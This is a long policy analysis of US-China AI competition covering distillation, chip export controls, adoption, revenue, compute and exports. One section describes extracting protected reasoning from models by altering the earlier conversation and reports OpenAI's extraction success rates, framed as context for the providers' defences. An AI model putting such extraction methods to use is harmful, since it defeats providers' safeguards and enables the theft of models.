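Detecting distillation requires finding patterns across many accounts, and honest customers can produce similar patterns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that people also use every common distillation method for harmless purposes. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its newest detector, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. If that low rate applied to accounts, a service with ten million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to 10,000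 of them.

The American companies could catch more distillation by sharing what they know. Just Security reports that they had shared little as of April because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other.

OpenAI found that student models trained on a model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, at least for coding and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

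Anthropic already encrypted Claude's reasoning, but customers could sometimes get Claude to reveal it by altering the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that its service now rejects the reasoning if any earlier part of the conversation has changed. According to Zhou, Anthropic says its defences together have cut the amount of reasoning outsiders can extract by 90% to 99%.

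Many honest developers shorten or edit long conversations for good reasons, and they now have to rewrite their software or run the model without its earlier reasoning, which uses more tokens. O'Shei objects that customers also lose an early warning, because the reasoning is often where they can first see an agent going wrong.

The agencies recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, since a distiller who knew would switch accounts. The bad answers could spread through the distiller's whole training set before anyone noticed. But SecureWorld points out that honest heavy users can now wonder whether their answers are being degraded. A company that gives a hospital or an engineer worse answers by mistake could do real harm.

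None of these defences stops a distiller from switching to another provider's models, as Moonshot did with Google and Meta. A distiller needs only one good teacher, so the quality of the best poorly protected model largely limits what it can gain. Anthropic has therefore called on other American providers to adopt similar defences.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify companies responsible for model theft. The government would then publish a list of them and consider adding each one to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

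Sanctions would hurt some American companies as well. Cloud providers would have to screen customers more closely, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models could find it hard to keep using those models. According to the Global Times, nearly 200 US start-ups have asked the government not to cut off access to them. China has promised countermeasures if the US punishes Chinese companies, and its control of rare earths makes that threat credible.

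A narrower proposal in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models made by ten Chinese developers, or models derived from them. It would protect the Pentagon's own systems but do little to stop distillation, because these companies earn most of their money elsewhere.

Keeping a model in-house is the surest defence against distillation, and a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview also makes large-scale extraction much harder. But when a developer delays or restricts release, it loses revenue it could spend on chips, rivals with open models win customers, and most of the people the model could help have to wait.

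### Distillation and chip controls

Distillation weakens chip controls because the teacher model's share of the computation runs on American chips. A Chinese developer that sends a hard problem to Claude gets the result of an expensive computation without importing or renting chips. It also benefits from the failed experiments that went into developing Claude. Tighter chip controls make distillation more attractive because they make the compute it replaces harder to get.

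Anthropic argues that export controls also limit distillation, because extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips". That is doubtful for the step of training on the extracted answers. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 once on all 809 billion tokens in the Alibaba estimate would take about 1.8 × 10²³ operations. The 757 H100s that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence could finish that in about a week.

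The argument is much stronger for pretraining and RL, which take far more compute. Chip controls that hold back Chinese base models may also reduce what those models learn from each answer from an American model, since a student model can learn less from a teacher model that is too far ahead.

Anthropic also says that Chinese progress looks like evidence against export controls only because people overlook distillation. This could be true, but it makes the policy hard to fault, since supporters could take a wide gap between US and Chinese models as proof that controls work and still attribute a narrow one to cheating. Judging this claim requires an independent estimate of how much distillation contributed, and nobody has published one.

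Restrictions on distillation and on chips reinforce each other. A developer that loses access to its teacher model has to find good solutions by trial and error, which requires the chips that export controls withhold. Moonshot is the most exposed because it depended on both American models and rented American chips. If it loses all its overseas compute, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. To avoid this, it is looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

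## Adoption at home: who puts AI to use, and who earns from it

ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, yet China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both use and revenue affect national leadership. A country that uses a slightly weaker model widely may gain more than one that uses the best model narrowly, and revenue helps pay for the chips for the next model.

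### Ding's case for adoption over invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that adoption matters more than invention. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he points out that a general-purpose technology such as electricity has potential users in nearly every industry, and has its full effect only when they take it up. Historically this has taken decades, long enough for differences in the speed of adoption to outweigh a head start in invention.

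Ding's evidence comes from earlier industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, largely because its factories adopted machine tools and standardised parts more widely. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in several branches of electronics, but American companies used computers across more of the economy. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the policies that mattered were those that trained many people to use the technology.

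In testimony to the Senate, Ding (2023) argued that judging China by its innovation is misleading because the country is worse at spreading new technology than at developing it. People often cite Ding's theory for nearly the opposite conclusion, that China will win because its government pushes adoption so hard. Ding testified before the rise of DeepSeek and before China's current adoption programme, so the judgement may be out of date even if the theory is right.

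A country with weaker models can make up for them by using AI more widely, but how much more widely depends on the work. In OpenAI's internal data, agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. On such tasks, a country seven months behind would need twice as much use to get the same benefit, and one five months behind would need about 1.6 times as much. For sorting invoices, last year's model may be nearly as good as this year's, so slightly wider use would be enough to make up the difference.

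The main objection to Ding's argument is that AI may not behave like electricity. If AI speeds up AI research, being first could bring advantages that no earlier technology gave. A few experts with the best hacking model can also do more damage than many people using a weaker one. Ding accepts some of this, telling the Senate that the argument concerned economic growth and had "less bearing" on other ways AI affects national security. AI may also do part of the work of adoption, since an agent that can rewrite a company's software replaces some of the engineers Ding's theory depends on, though it can't replace old machinery. Ding's argument is therefore more convincing about factories over twenty years than about cyberattacks over the next two.

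### How widely each country uses AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. The share of employees using AI can exceed the share of businesses because large firms employ many people and some employees use chatbots without their employer's involvement.

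Chinese figures mostly count app users and tokens. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张's summary of Epoch AI's research on Chinese AI revenue, gives Alibaba's Qwen app about 170 million monthly users and DeepSeek about 130 million. Adding these to Doubao's 380 million would count many people more than once, because many use several apps. *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, quotes a Chinese official who put daily use of Chinese models at about 140 trillion tokens in March, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024.

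That is about 100,000 tokens a day for every person in China, roughly the length of a novel. Most of them must come from software calling models rather than people chatting. Token counts also rise when agents are wasteful, so they measure computing activity better than benefit.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of businesses using AI | about 25% | no matching figure here |
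| Share of employees using AI daily | 16% | no matching figure here |
| Monthly users of the most popular domestic app | no matching figure here | about 380 million |
| Tokens a day | no matching figure here | about 140 trillion |

None of these figures shows which country is ahead. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users don't help either, since they are spread around the world.

The think tank RAND applied the same measure to China and the United States, but to companies that develop AI rather than those that use it. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that only about a fifth of AI developers in each country build foundation models, while the rest make products for particular tasks. American firms are more concentrated in software, health care, science and cybersecurity, and Chinese firms in robotics, manufacturing, transport and energy. This suggests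 that the two countries are adopting AI in different industries, which would make a single ranking of adoption misleading even with better data.

### AI Plus and the factory plan

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost many industries and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

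In January 2026 the industry ministry and seven other agencies added a plan for manufacturing. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose models in deep use in factories, 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 showcase applications.

These targets are a poor test of success. A phone with an AI assistant could count towards the 70% even if its owner never opens the assistant, and a factory can install an agent without producing more. The American business survey has a similar weakness, but at least it is based on companies' answers about their use of AI.

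Evidence of results is patchy. Z.ai built models for a state-owned company in Hangzhou to help with public transport, flood prevention and the upkeep of roads and bridges, the kind of project AI Plus is meant to encourage. But 张 reports that custom installations on clients' own systems fell from 74% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. The company was moving away from this work because delivery and maintenance costs made it hard to expand. Ding's theory would predict this problem, because each installation needs skilled people.

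Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Chan. That is impressive for a new industry but tiny for a country with as many factories as China. Chan also considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving technology, despite China's strength in making vehicles.

AI has quickly changed China's short online drama industry. Producers released about 128,000 dramas in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025, and AI generated more than 95% of the new ones. Output rose because ByteDance's video model cut production costs, which shows how quickly producers can adopt AI when a product needs no new machinery.

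### Why so many users bring in so little money

Epoch AI finds that the six Chinese firms earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison uses the annualised figures below, which scale recent revenue up to a full year.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
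| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The lower figure for DeepSeek comes from the research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Rhodium's other estimates are almost identical to Epoch AI's, probably because both rely on the same company disclosures, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

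The comparison leaves out some AI income on both sides. ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures mainly cover sales of model access. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion of revenue from AI-related products in the second quarter, a rate of about $7.3 billion a year. Using that figure would raise the Chinese share from 10% to 15%, but a fair comparison would also have to include the AI revenue of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

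Users outside China are also reluctant to pay for apps. About 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT's users that year. Prices differ more, with Z.ai's chatbot subscription at 79 yuan a month (about $12) and ChatGPT Plus at $20.

The difference is much larger for work done through models. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarises Rhodium's report, puts the cost per task at $0.04 to $0.50 for most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 for the top Claude models. Competition keeps Chinese prices down. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) finds that Chinese developers cut some prices by as much as 99% within six months, although at least one has begun to charge frontier prices.

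Open weights make it harder still to turn use into revenue. When GLM-5.3 Flash was released in August 2026, its developer, Z.ai, handled 88% of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Other companies downloaded the weights and offered the same model, eight of them at lower prices. Twenty days later, Z.ai's share was 22%, and its own traffic had fallen by 70% even though total use of the model had grown by 17%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

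Large companies can earn money from AI through their other businesses. The makers of AI-generated dramas advertise on ByteDance's video app Douyin, and an industry insider put their spending at up to 120 million yuan a day. At that peak rate, a full year's spending would exceed $6 billion, well above ByteDance's revenue from selling access to its models. Moonshot has no video app or cloud business that could benefit in this way.

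### Revenue, credit and chips

A developer's research budget is limited to the revenue left after serving customers, plus what it can raise from investors and lenders. Anthropic had about $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on training.

Rhodium puts Anthropic's 2026 gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 65%. On $65 billion of revenue, that leaves $42 billion a year. The margins are about 45% at DeepSeek, 26% at Z.ai and 18% at MiniMax, which together have about $1 billion left. Anthropic has roughly 40 times as much left as the three combined, on only about 20 times the revenue.

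Chinese companies also get less compute for their money. At the chip prices Epoch AI assumes, a dollar spent on Nvidia chips buys 3.4 times as much compute as a dollar spent on Huawei chips. A company that spent all its revenue on Huawei chips would therefore get about 3% as much compute as a company with ten times the revenue that spent it all on Nvidia chips.

AI companies can borrow against expected revenue to buy chips. Epoch AI identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged in early 2026, before the company's revenue jumped. About $35 billion pays for Google's TPU chips and $15 billion for data centres. Broadcom and Google agreed to support much of the debt under certain conditions, so the lenders didn't rely on Anthropic alone. A Chinese start-up with little revenue and no such partner would find it hard to borrow on that scale.

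China's AI spending, however, depends much less on what its models earn. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, about 13 times the annualised revenue of the country's main AI developers. It estimates US data-centre investment at about $800 billion. The US therefore leads China by about six to one in investment, compared with ten to one in revenue. The credit-rating firm Moody's expects a similar ratio, according to Caixin Global (2026).

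Parent companies provide much of the money for AI. Alibaba and ByteDance can fund it from shopping and advertising, but the spending is starting to strain cash flow. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Tencent's turned negative for the first time in the second quarter, mostly because it prepaid about 51 billion yuan for computing power, according to NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2*.

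The state matters most in hardware. State funds and related institutions supply about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI overall, but 47% in chips and servers. Banks, mostly state-owned, supply another 14% of the investment in chips and servers. This money can build factories and data centres that private investors would avoid. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* notes that the money can't guarantee customers will pay for the resulting services.

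Start-ups rely on investors. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, about six times what customers pay them in a year. Their valuations depend on rapid growth. Rhodium puts DeepSeek's valuation at 163 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot's at 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. A fall in share prices could cut off this money quickly.

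For now, China has a greater shortage of chips than of money. At $20,000 each, Huawei's entire 2026 output of 1.5 million chips would cost $30 billion, about a fifth of China's planned infrastructure spending. Higher revenue would therefore raise chip prices more than it would increase the number of chips in China. Rhodium expects financing to become an important limit alongside chip supply. That seems more likely once Huawei can make enough chips for its customers.

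### Too few chips in China, too little power in the United States

Every answer needs inference compute, so the developer of a popular model can run out of chips. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users in July 2026, after releasing Kimi K3, because it lacked computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Some Chinese developers now charge more during busy hours, which moves less urgent work to times when chips would otherwise be idle.

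A rough calculation shows how much compute China's token use could require. A model like DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations:

140 trillion tokens × 37 billion parameters × 2 ≈ 10²⁵ operations a day

About 300,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do this. That is nearly a fifth of the compute Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The true figure could be several times higher because inference often runs less efficiently. It could also be lower because many services use smaller models and save work on repeated text. Use has grown more than a thousandfold in about two years. Another tenfold rise would take 3 million H100s at the same efficiency, more than China's likely total at the end of 2026.

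China's goals of spreading AI use and training new models therefore compete for the same chips. Wider use through AI Plus leaves fewer chips for training unless models need less compute to run, which helps explain why Chinese developers work so hard on efficiency. DeepSeek has chosen to favour training, which Epoch AI estimates takes more than 70% of its compute.

American companies have far more chips than Chinese companies but may struggle to power them. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) reports that CICC, a state-backed Chinese investment firm, sees the same contrast. The International Energy Agency expects US data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. That is an average of about 49 gigawatts.

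China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, according to Chan. If those solar and wind plants ran at a fifth of their capacity on average, they would supply about 86 gigawatts. Most of that will go to other users, but plenty will be left for data centres.

A power shortage would limit American adoption mainly by delaying new data centres. Developers would have to split their existing chips between customers and research, as Chinese developers do now, and could raise prices to hold down demand. Large companies would probably keep paying for valuable work such as programming, while users with less to gain would switch to smaller models or do without. Faster permits, grid connections and deliveries of electrical transformers would ease the shortage.

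## Distribution abroad: whose chips, clouds and models other countries use

A country can also lead in AI by supplying other countries. American companies dominate exports of chips, cloud computing and paid models. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which bring in little money because anyone can download them free.

### Four layers of exports

A country can export AI chips, computing power from its companies' data centres, AI models, or finished applications such as chatbots and customer-service software. The table lists open and closed models in separate rows because they work so differently as exports.

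| Layer | Leader abroad | Evidence | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | United States | Huawei has shelved its foreign sales of AI chips | Installed chips keep working, but no new ones arrive |
| Data centres and cloud | United States | Each of the largest US cloud companies owns more AI compute than all Chinese companies together | Service can stop at once |
| Closed models | United States | OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI firms | Service can stop at once |
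| Open-weight models | China | 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models | Existing copies keep working |
| Applications | Probably the United States | ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users worldwide | Service can stop at once |

The evidence on cloud and closed models includes the companies' domestic sales, so it shows who can supply other countries better than it shows how much those countries buy. The chip market outside the two leaders is fairly small. Epoch AI's customs figures leave about 18% of new AI compute since 2022 for all other countries combined. Nvidia can also easily do without the Chinese market. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July, and that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of it.

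### What a supplier gains

A supplier's power to cut customers off gets the most attention. A cutoff takes effect immediately for cloud services and closed models but slowly for chips. Even with chips, it may take effect fast enough to matter. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate a country with 3% of the total would have only 1% a year after its last delivery.

*Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 scenario project, argues that owning a meaningful share of the world's compute protects a continent because foreign governments and companies will hesitate to restrict its access. Owning chips protects against a cloud company switching off its service, but it does little if a chip supplier stops deliveries. A data centre on European soil that belongs to an American company may not protect Europe from either.

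A supplier that uses this power also gives other customers a reason to seek alternatives. Chan told Congress that two rounds of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and under Biden, sharply accelerated China's chip programme. Smaller countries can't build their own chip industry, but they can buy from more than one supplier.

Companies that run a model for customers also see the requests, which is how Anthropic could trace suspected distillers. A developer gets no such data when its model runs on someone else's server. Influence over standards is harder to measure. Nvidia clearly has it, since so much AI software is written for CUDA. It looks weak at the model layer, because customers can switch models quickly and switch back. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of use on OpenRouter,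 a marketplace where developers can switch between models, in March 2026 to more than half by the summer.

### How widely other countries use Chinese models

China leads in downloads of open models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Lambert and Brand are linked to a project that campaigns for more American open models. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026.

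The Chinese share of model downloads may have risen less than it appears. A Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder put it at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just above the American 15.8%. Hugging Face (2026) puts it at 41% over the past year, but also finds that about half of all downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. If the 41% excludes those downloads, the Chinese share of all downloads is roughly 20%, not far above Stanford's figure.

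Download counts also provide little information about the large models that compete at the frontier. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own study, reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and that no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. By comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters. The counts include downloads by a Brazilian online shop that uses a small Qwen model to sort search results, as well as those by a test program that fetches the same file every night.

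Paid use is better evidence. Chinese models have a large share of it on OpenRouter, but OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* puts OpenRouter's traffic at about 3 trillion tokens a day. Google's Gemini handled about 14 trillion a day through its developer service in late 2025, and OpenAI about 8.6 trillion. These figures come from different months, so the comparison is rough, but half of OpenRouter's traffic would be about 7% of Google's and OpenAI's combined traffic. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around on price, while large companies often buy directly from the model's developer.

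### Why companies choose free models, and what the developers get

Price is the obvious reason Chinese models are spreading. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese models spread on the marketplace. Chan cites Airbnb, whose customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen and whose chief executive called the model fast, capable and inexpensive.

A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so it needn't send its records abroad. It can also adapt the model, for instance by training it further on a local language. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models have a licence that lets companies use and adapt them commercially, while comparable models often came with more restrictive terms, as Hugging Face noted in 2025. Alibaba now counts more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen.

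*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which leads to more adoption. This is partly plausible, because outsiders publish adapted versions, report faults and write software that makes the models easier to run. But the loop doesn't bring in customers' requests or money, the two things that help a closed developer most.

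Open weights also give the developer hardly any control. Beijing could order Chinese companies to stop publishing new models, but it couldn't recall the copies already on servers in Jakarta or São Paulo. Those copies would then fall behind the frontier by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. They would still keep whatever the developer trained into them, such as their treatment of topics that China censors, unless users train it out.

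Some Chinese companies now want more of the revenue from their models. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, its most capable model, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Keeping the weights private stops other companies from offering the same model more cheaply. It also stops customers from hosting the model themselves, and a foreign ministry that was happy to run Qwen on its own servers may not want to send its documents to Alibaba. Alibaba seems to expect that smaller free models will keep developers in its ecosystem while the best one earns money.

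American developers could regain some of this market by publishing stronger open models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* argued that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS showed the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026, even if far fewer people used them. That didn't happen. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December, is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chan suggests that the US government pay American laboratories to publish open models, since they have little commercial reason to do so.

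### The American export packages

Under an executive order from President Trump, the US Commerce Department invited groups of companies to offer hardware, data services, models, security and applications as complete packages that the government would promote abroad. The programme is officially called the American SI Exports Program because the administration calls AI "Super Intelligence". By July 2026 it had received 78 applications, three times as many as the department expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

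On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups. US commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of packages, and the groups on it get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal loans (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal, without offering every layer.

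The programme may mostly support deals that companies would have made anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it as economic statecraft rather than to approve such deals. For example, Salesforce, a business-software company that leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The single-deal option makes the problem worse because it drops the requirement that most distinguished the programme from ordinary trade promotion.

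Faster licence reviews could still make a real difference for chips, because a sale can depend on a licence. Speeding up reviews depends on having enough staff, and IANS reports that officials at both the Commerce and State departments warned they had too few.

No Chinese company can offer a comparable package abroad in 2026. Chan reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services overseas, particularly in emerging markets. But US rules restrict sales of advanced American chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever their data centres are, and Huawei has no chips to spare. Chinese companies also have less money to invest. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

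Countries that adopt Chinese models may eventually adopt Chinese chips too. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp supported Huawei's and Cambricon's chips from the day of its release, according to Hugging Face. That support would make it easier for a foreign company already running DeepSeek's models to try Huawei's hardware, once Huawei has chips to sell abroad.

### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf states have money, energy and good relations with Washington, and they have signed the largest export deals. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). That November the US approved the first large chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval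 for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Qatar got its own deal a year later (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

| Buyer | Chips allowed | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 H100e |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 H100e |
| QAI (Qatar), through 2028 | Up to 100,000 | 250,000 H100e |
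| US companies in Qatar, through 2028 | Up to 200,000 | 500,000 H100e |

The last column counts each chip as 2.5 H100e, which is probably too low for chips that Qatar will buy in 2028. Even so, each of the first two approvals covers slightly more computing power than Huawei's Horinger site.

The approvals and construction so far are much smaller than the announcements. According to KFGO, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. That is about 17 times as many as the first approval allowed. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi were complete by 8 December 2026. The planned total is five gigawatts, so this is 4% of it. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 200 megawatts can power at most about 240,000 H100 equivalents.

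In July 2026 the UAE got the best terms of any Gulf state. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets the country's government and a list of approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other American companies, as well as two Emirati ones. Judging by Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, these two appear to be G42 and its subsidiary Core42. They must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence.

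Technology was only part of the reason. The rule cites the UAE's role in the American military operation against Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the chips as a reward for that role. So the US gains influence by promising chips as well as by threatening to withhold them.

Gulf investors may also help finance American AI companies. When OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

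### Selling widely or controlling tightly

Every chip sold abroad brings in revenue and makes a customer more dependent on American technology, but a Chinese developer may also end up using it. The US government acted on both concerns on 16 November 2026, when it named the 33 export groups and issued the rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Qatar deal followed a week later.

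The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues for selling chips widely, on the grounds that the United States needs data centres overseas to keep more total compute than China. But Europe 2031 points out that the chip supply chain already runs close to its maximum, so each chip installed in Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for Texas. Overseas sites therefore add to American compute only if the chips would otherwise sit unused at home for lack of electricity, and if American companies get to use them. The first condition may well hold, because a power shortage is likely in the United States.

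Washington has tried to reconcile the two aims through American ownership. Companies based in the United States are exempt from the new licences in the five countries if they file reports. Two thirds of Qatar's chips are for American operators, and G42 must either become American by April 2027 or apply again for its privileges. Where an American company runs the site, the host country gets a data centre, jobs and perhaps faster service, but the company decides who uses the chips.

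This is a poor deal for the five countries, whose own operators now have to wait for licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also add countries, and it has threatened to downgrade the export status of those that tolerate evasion (Bureau of Industry and Security). The same document formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau never enforced.

Customers may turn to China, as opponents of the Diffusion Rule warned. In 2026 that risk is small for chips, because Huawei can't fill its orders at home. The risk will grow if Huawei's output rises by 2028 as Epoch AI projects. If the licences are slow to come until then, some of the five may welcome a second supplier, even one with weaker chips.

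Other countries can already get AI models from a second supplier, China. A Brazilian company can download Qwen and run it on Nvidia chips in São Paulo, and the November rule doesn't appear to prevent this, since the company isn't Chinese. Selling American hardware therefore doesn't ensure that customers use American models.

### Could another country join the leaders?

Compute is a useful first test. Europe 2031 estimates that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, with a little under 70% in the United States and about 15% in China. Gigawatts overstate China's computing power because its chips use more electricity for the same work. The table compares other places' planned compute with the American share and puts each ratio into the lag formula, using the growth rates from its middle row (threefold a year for compute and 2.83-fold for algorithms).

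| | Compute in 2031 | Share of world | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, if it adopts a much more ambitious policy | 56 GW | 15% | 8 months |
| Europe, on current plans | 21 GW | 5.6% | 14 months |
| India, announced sites | 5 GW | 1.3% | 22 months |
| UAE, announced campus | 5 GW | 1.3% | 22 months |
| South Korea, announced sites | 4 GW | 1.1% | 23 months |

These lags are optimistic because they assume that companies finish every announced site and that a local developer gets all the compute, although American companies will use much of it. But the formula may also overstate the lags, because China's measured lag is about half the predicted one. Slower growth in compute, which Europe 2031 expects by 2031, would make all the lags longer.

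**Europe** is the only one with a plausible route to Chinese levels of compute, but it hasn't funded it. The European Commission wants up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres, for €30 billion, a third of it public money. Only about €1 billion of that is committed, which Stan compares to a day of Nvidia's data-centre sales. At $1.15 to the euro, the full €30 billion would be about $35 billion, roughly the capital cost of Colossus 2, a single American data centre. Split across seven sites, that money would help European researchers and companies but wouldn't put a European developer at the frontier.

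Europe's stronger source of leverage is ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Europe 2031 describes a scenario in which Europe uses its place in the supply chain to obtain more American-made chips. This leverage is limited because ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a hold over the company. **South Korea** is in a similar position. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so South Korea and Nvidia depend on each other about equally. That should secure the country a steady supply of chips, though it needs more than chips to produce a frontier model.

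**The Gulf states** have the money to build at scale, and G42's chief executive has talked of exporting AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. But G42 must either become American or ask Washington again for approval, which makes it an odd foundation for an independent AI power. A more realistic role for the Gulf states is as hosts and investors with a stake in the American leaders.

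**India**'s announced sites would give it as much compute as the UAE's campus, but for a population more than a hundred times larger, so Indian companies will probably rely on efficient models and rented capacity for years. **Japan** restricts sales of its chipmaking tools to China in coordination with the United States, yet Chan reports that Japanese teams build on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. A country can run a Chinese model on American chips and keep its data at home, but it still depends on the United States for more chips and on Chinese developers for new free models. Qwen4-Max shows that new free models aren't guaranteed either.

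## What published scenarios of future leadership say

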